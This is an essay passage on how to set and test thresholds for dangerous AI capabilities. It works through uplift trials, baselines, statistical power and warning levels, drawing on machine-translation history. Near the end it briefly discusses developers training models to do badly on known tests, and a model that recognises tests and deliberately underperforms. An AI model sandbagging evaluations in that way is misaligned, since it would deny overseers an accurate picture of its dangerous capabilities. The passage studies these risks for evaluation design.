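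Gupta and colleagues' results show how far proxies can diverge. One of their measures searched the model's conversations for instructional words such as "procedure" together with scientific terms. In all four fields, at least 96% of the attack plans written with the model's help passed, so the measure did not usefully distinguish between them. Experts judged the model's instruction to be of expert quality in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the field. But even excellent instruction can add little to what people could have found online, and participants with the model wrote materially better plans in only one of the four fields.

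The part of the task a proxy covers also matters. Suppose an attack has four stages, and a novice without AI has a 90% chance of completing each of the first three but only a 5% chance of completing the last. The chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or 3.6%. A model that raised the three easy stages to 100% would increase the overall chance to only 5%, while a model that raised the hard stage to 50% would increase it to 36%. A test of only the easy stages would detect the first model but miss the second, which is more dangerous.

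A test plan could include a table like this one:

| Proxy | Why it might understate the danger | Why it might overstate the danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written questions | The model refuses or holds back | Answering does not require practical skill |
| Experts' ratings of plans | Experts dismiss an unusual method that would work | Fluent writing hides a fatal error |
| Automated hacking exercises | The testers allow too few attempts or poor tools | Nobody is defending the target |
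| Laboratory trials with novices | Participants use the model badly or run out of time | The harmless task is easier than the real one |

Reviewers can use such a table to see what further evidence to ask for, though it won't make the proxies valid. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for the same purpose, and warn that weak links between a test and what it is meant to measure can lead to poorly grounded policy.

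### The baseline

In WMT's 2024 English–German contest, a system could beat one of two human translations but not the other. A threshold for AI therefore needs to specify what the system is compared with. For uplift, the comparison is usually with similar people working without the model.

The task has to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. In the pilot laboratory trial, volunteers without AI completed most of the protocol, so even an excellent assistant could have improved their results only slightly.

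Comparison groups without AI are also becoming harder to find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, points out that search engines now include AI features and that participants may use commercial AI tools after hours. Either would make the model under test look less helpful than it is.

If the baseline includes last year's AI, small gains can add up to a large one without any model crossing the limit. Suppose the limit is a gain of five percentage points, and each of five successive models adds four points to what people could do with its predecessor. Together they add 20 points, but none crosses the limit. Anthropic avoids this in CB-2 by comparing with the best models of 2023. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies instead measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry.

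When harm is measured in money, the choice of baseline can matter more than what the model does. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. A 10% increase is therefore $50 billion on the first baseline and about $1.7 billion on the second.

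*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends publishing scores for people alone, the AI alone, and both together. If the AI scores higher alone than with a person, the user may be limiting their joint performance, and a little user training could increase how much the AI helps.

### Unseen inputs

In 1954 the Georgetown team chose the test sentences and then fitted the dictionary codes to them. Today's developers can avoid fitting a system to its test by having outsiders write the tasks and keep them secret until the test. Secrecy is sensible anyway for tasks that test weapons capabilities.

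Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) partly follow this advice in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote new questions for their benchmark and published only about a fifth of them. But they work for Google and Google DeepMind, and the benchmark compares Google's models with those of other companies.

They also started only from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. This overstates the ordinary failure rate, as WMT's deliberately hard texts do. Estimating that rate requires a random sample, like the sentences Carroll drew for ALPAC.

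### A worked uplift trial

When Microsoft defined human parity in 2018, it treated a failure to find a difference between machine and human translations as a finding that they were equal. Evaluators would make the same mistake in a safety test if they treated a failure to find uplift as evidence of safety.

Suppose researchers randomly assign 160 novices to two groups of 80. Everyone attempts the same harmless laboratory task, one group with the internet and the other with the internet and an AI model. Eight people succeed without the model (10%) and 16 succeed with it (20%).

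The success rate rises by 10 percentage points, from 10% to 20%, so the best estimate is that the model doubles a novice's chance of success. The standard error of the gain is √(0.1 × 0.9/80 + 0.2 × 0.8/80), or about 5.6 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −1 to 21 points. The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. But a gain of 21 points would take the success rate from 10% to 31%, so the trial has not ruled out a tripling.

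The trial was also too small. If the model doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial with 80 people per arm has only about a 42% chance of producing a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 200 people per arm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that reports make clear what a trial did and did not have the power to detect.

Even the choice of statistical test can change the conclusion, so someone who chose the test after seeing the data could pick one that gave the result they wanted. Researchers looking only for an increase could use a one-sided z-test, which gives p = 0.04 for these results, or a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which gives p = 0.06. At the usual 5% cutoff, only the z-test result is statistically significant evidence of uplift.

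Gupta and colleagues set their rule in advance. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and cover at least 10% of the measure's range. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. The rule is clear, but it requires researchers to prove that the model helps, so a trial that is too small will usually find no material improvement even if the model does help.

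*Principles and Guidelines* sets a stricter standard, p < 0.005, for new claims about cause and effect. This is sensible for a scientific claim that AI improves performance, but using it as a trigger for safeguards would make false reassurance more likely. To offset this, the illustrative trial would need about 340 people per arm instead of 200.

A safer rule would keep the safeguards unless the trial rules out a gain large enough to matter. If the developer and a regulator agree on a margin of five points, the upper end of the 95% interval for the gain must be below five, much as in one half of an equivalence test. The illustrative trial is far from meeting this requirement. If the model gave no help, researchers would need about 565 people per arm for an 80% chance of meeting it.

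The report on the pilot trial argues that uplift studies do not have to give a single unambiguous answer, because they do not currently feed into "go/no-go" decisions. That is fair for exploratory research, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs a rule, even if the rule has more than two outcomes.

### A trial with 153 novices

The illustrative numbers resemble those of a real experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. They worked without human guidance on five harmless tasks that modelled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

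The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, though four of its members reported using them occasionally. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group had produced each sample.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The interval for the difference is about −10 to 7 percentage points, so this trial would not have cleared the models under the five-point rule either.

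The tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people succeeded with language models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The researchers had specified beforehand that the main analysis would include everyone, so they could not pick the more striking comparison.

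Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence). They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but it makes better use of the data. They conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures. The main result alone is too imprecise to support that. The pooled estimate supports a narrower conclusion, that the average benefit was probably modest and very large benefits were unlikely.

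### Ceiling and floor

A threshold for dangerous capabilities should depend on the best a model can do with good tools and repeated attempts, because an attacker may need only one success. A threshold for using a system without human review should instead depend on the level the system reaches every time.

A system's average success rate can be very different from its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts, or of succeeding every time. If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding at a dangerous task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50. If a translation system gets 99% of medical letters right, and its errors are also independent, it has only a 13% chance of translating a batch of 200 without a bad translation.

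Kelly and colleagues measured this difference on easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and asked 18 models each question several times. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. With four chances they passed every set, but when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they passed only 86% on average. Across all 18 models, the gap between these two pass rates ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

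A developer can sometimes raise the minimum quality of a system's output without improving its abilities. Météo's designers did this by having the system pass unfamiliar sentences to a human translator.

The ceiling also depends on the user, because 50 attempts are of little use to someone who cannot tell which one worked. Success is often obvious in hacking, but a novice in a laboratory may not recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason that high scores on biology tests did not lead to success in laboratory work.

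Their trial was not designed to measure the most help the models could give. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content, which was right for a safety test. But participants received only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for advice. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. A future trial could add an arm in which each novice works with a skilled user of language models, as the biologists did in Anthropic's crop exercise.

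### Warning levels and actions

Anyone who waited for machine translation to reach human parity before looking for effects on American translators would have started years too late. A warning level set at "good enough for many everyday purposes" would have prompted an earlier search.

For AI, the distance between the warning level and the threshold should depend on how long it takes to respond. If a test score has been rising by three points a month, and safeguards take six months to build and check, the warning should come at least 18 points below the threshold. It should come earlier if a single new model has ever raised the score by more than 18 points. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative, partly so that people can tell when they are approaching one.

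Partial progress may give earlier warning than complete success. Hong and colleagues divided four of their tasks into 22 steps. The language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of those steps, even though the groups hardly differed on the main outcome. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends using both benchmarks and human studies to watch for early signs.

In GALE, DARPA's translation programme, nobody had fixed the response to a missed target, and one team still planned the next phase after missing most of its Chinese targets. For AI, Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers pair each danger level with a measurable level of protection and commit to pausing if they cannot provide it. They found that companies tend to promise to develop protections instead of specifying them in advance.

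With the five-point margin, the pairing might look like this:

| 95% interval for the gain | Action |
| --- | --- |
| Entirely below 5 points | Release with ordinary safeguards and retest the next model |
| Includes 5 points | Keep the stronger safeguards and gather more evidence |
| Entirely above 5 points | Limit access to approved users, and pause release if outside testers can get around the safeguards |

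The illustrative trial, with its interval from −1 to 21, falls in the middle row.

After making a model safer, the developer should retest it on new scenarios, again written by outsiders. Gupta and colleagues report that training and better content filters brought their model below the limits it had exceeded, but the training targeted the specific weaknesses they had found. If the second test used the same scenarios as the first, some of the improvement may apply only to those scenarios, much as training on a translation metric can raise the score more than it improves the translations.

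### Revision

WMT's organisers changed their rules almost every year, usually for good reasons, and published plans before they had results.

A threshold for AI could have a similar yearly review, with any change applying only to later models. If a developer must change the wording sooner, it should judge the next model under both versions and publish both results. If Anthropic had done this with CB-2 in 2026, outsiders would know whether the new wording affected the decision on Mythos 5.

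Hong and colleagues faced the same problem on a small scale. After the trial, they lowered the threshold for success in one task because limits on the materials had made the original threshold unrealistic. They did this before learning which participants had used language models, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

### Too slow and too expensive?

This kind of testing is slow. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it the following February. Two new models came out during the eight-week trial, and the researchers made them available to participants. This kept the trial current but made it harder to tell which models the results described. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version, which makes the results easier to attribute but less current.

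Such testing is also expensive. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study attended an average of 37 sessions, or 148 hours. Running the same programme with the 565 people per arm needed for the five-point rule would take about 167,000 participant-hours, which at $25 an hour comes to more than $4 million before laboratory costs. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants, and also had to find experts to grade the plans.

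A developer doesn't have to run the trial. It can use cheap tests to look for warning signs and, if any appear, keep the stronger safeguards in place. A large trial is worth paying for only if its result could change what the developer does, and under this rule the developer pays for one when it wants to remove a safeguard. The rule also removes most of the pressure to finish the trial before a release, because the developer can release the model with its safeguards on.

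Findings of danger also stay useful longer than findings of safety. If novices did much better with a 2025 model, a stronger model without safeguards would probably help them at least as much. But a finding that a model gives little help may not hold for its successor, or even for the same model with better tools, so it should have an expiry date.

### Do precise thresholds invite gaming?

A developer that knows the exact threshold can aim just below it. It might train a model to do badly on the known test, or stop testing as soon as the result is favourable. Translation researchers, who wanted high scores rather than low ones, also tuned their systems to a known metric, BLEU, for almost two decades.

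Keeping the test tasks secret and changing them each time removes much of this risk. The outcome, the margin and the action can still be public. Using proxies with different faults also helps, because a developer would have to game all of them at once. These measures would not reliably catch a model that recognised tests and deliberately underperformed.

Vague thresholds are no harder to game than precise ones. A company whose limit is "significant" help can decide after a test that the help was not significant, without manipulating the test. Anterola and colleagues argue that when thresholds are hard to compare, a company can adopt a weaker one than its rivals and still claim to have made similar commitments. They propose a common minimum standard with a shared way of measuring it, while letting any company set a stricter one.

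A better objection is that stating a guess as a precise number can make it look well founded. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus on the best way to model AI risks. The methods used for nuclear reactors assume that engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose model. The five-point margin and the 10% minimum that Gupta and colleagues used are both guesses. A developer should say so, publish the reasoning, and show how the decision would change if the margin were two points or ten.
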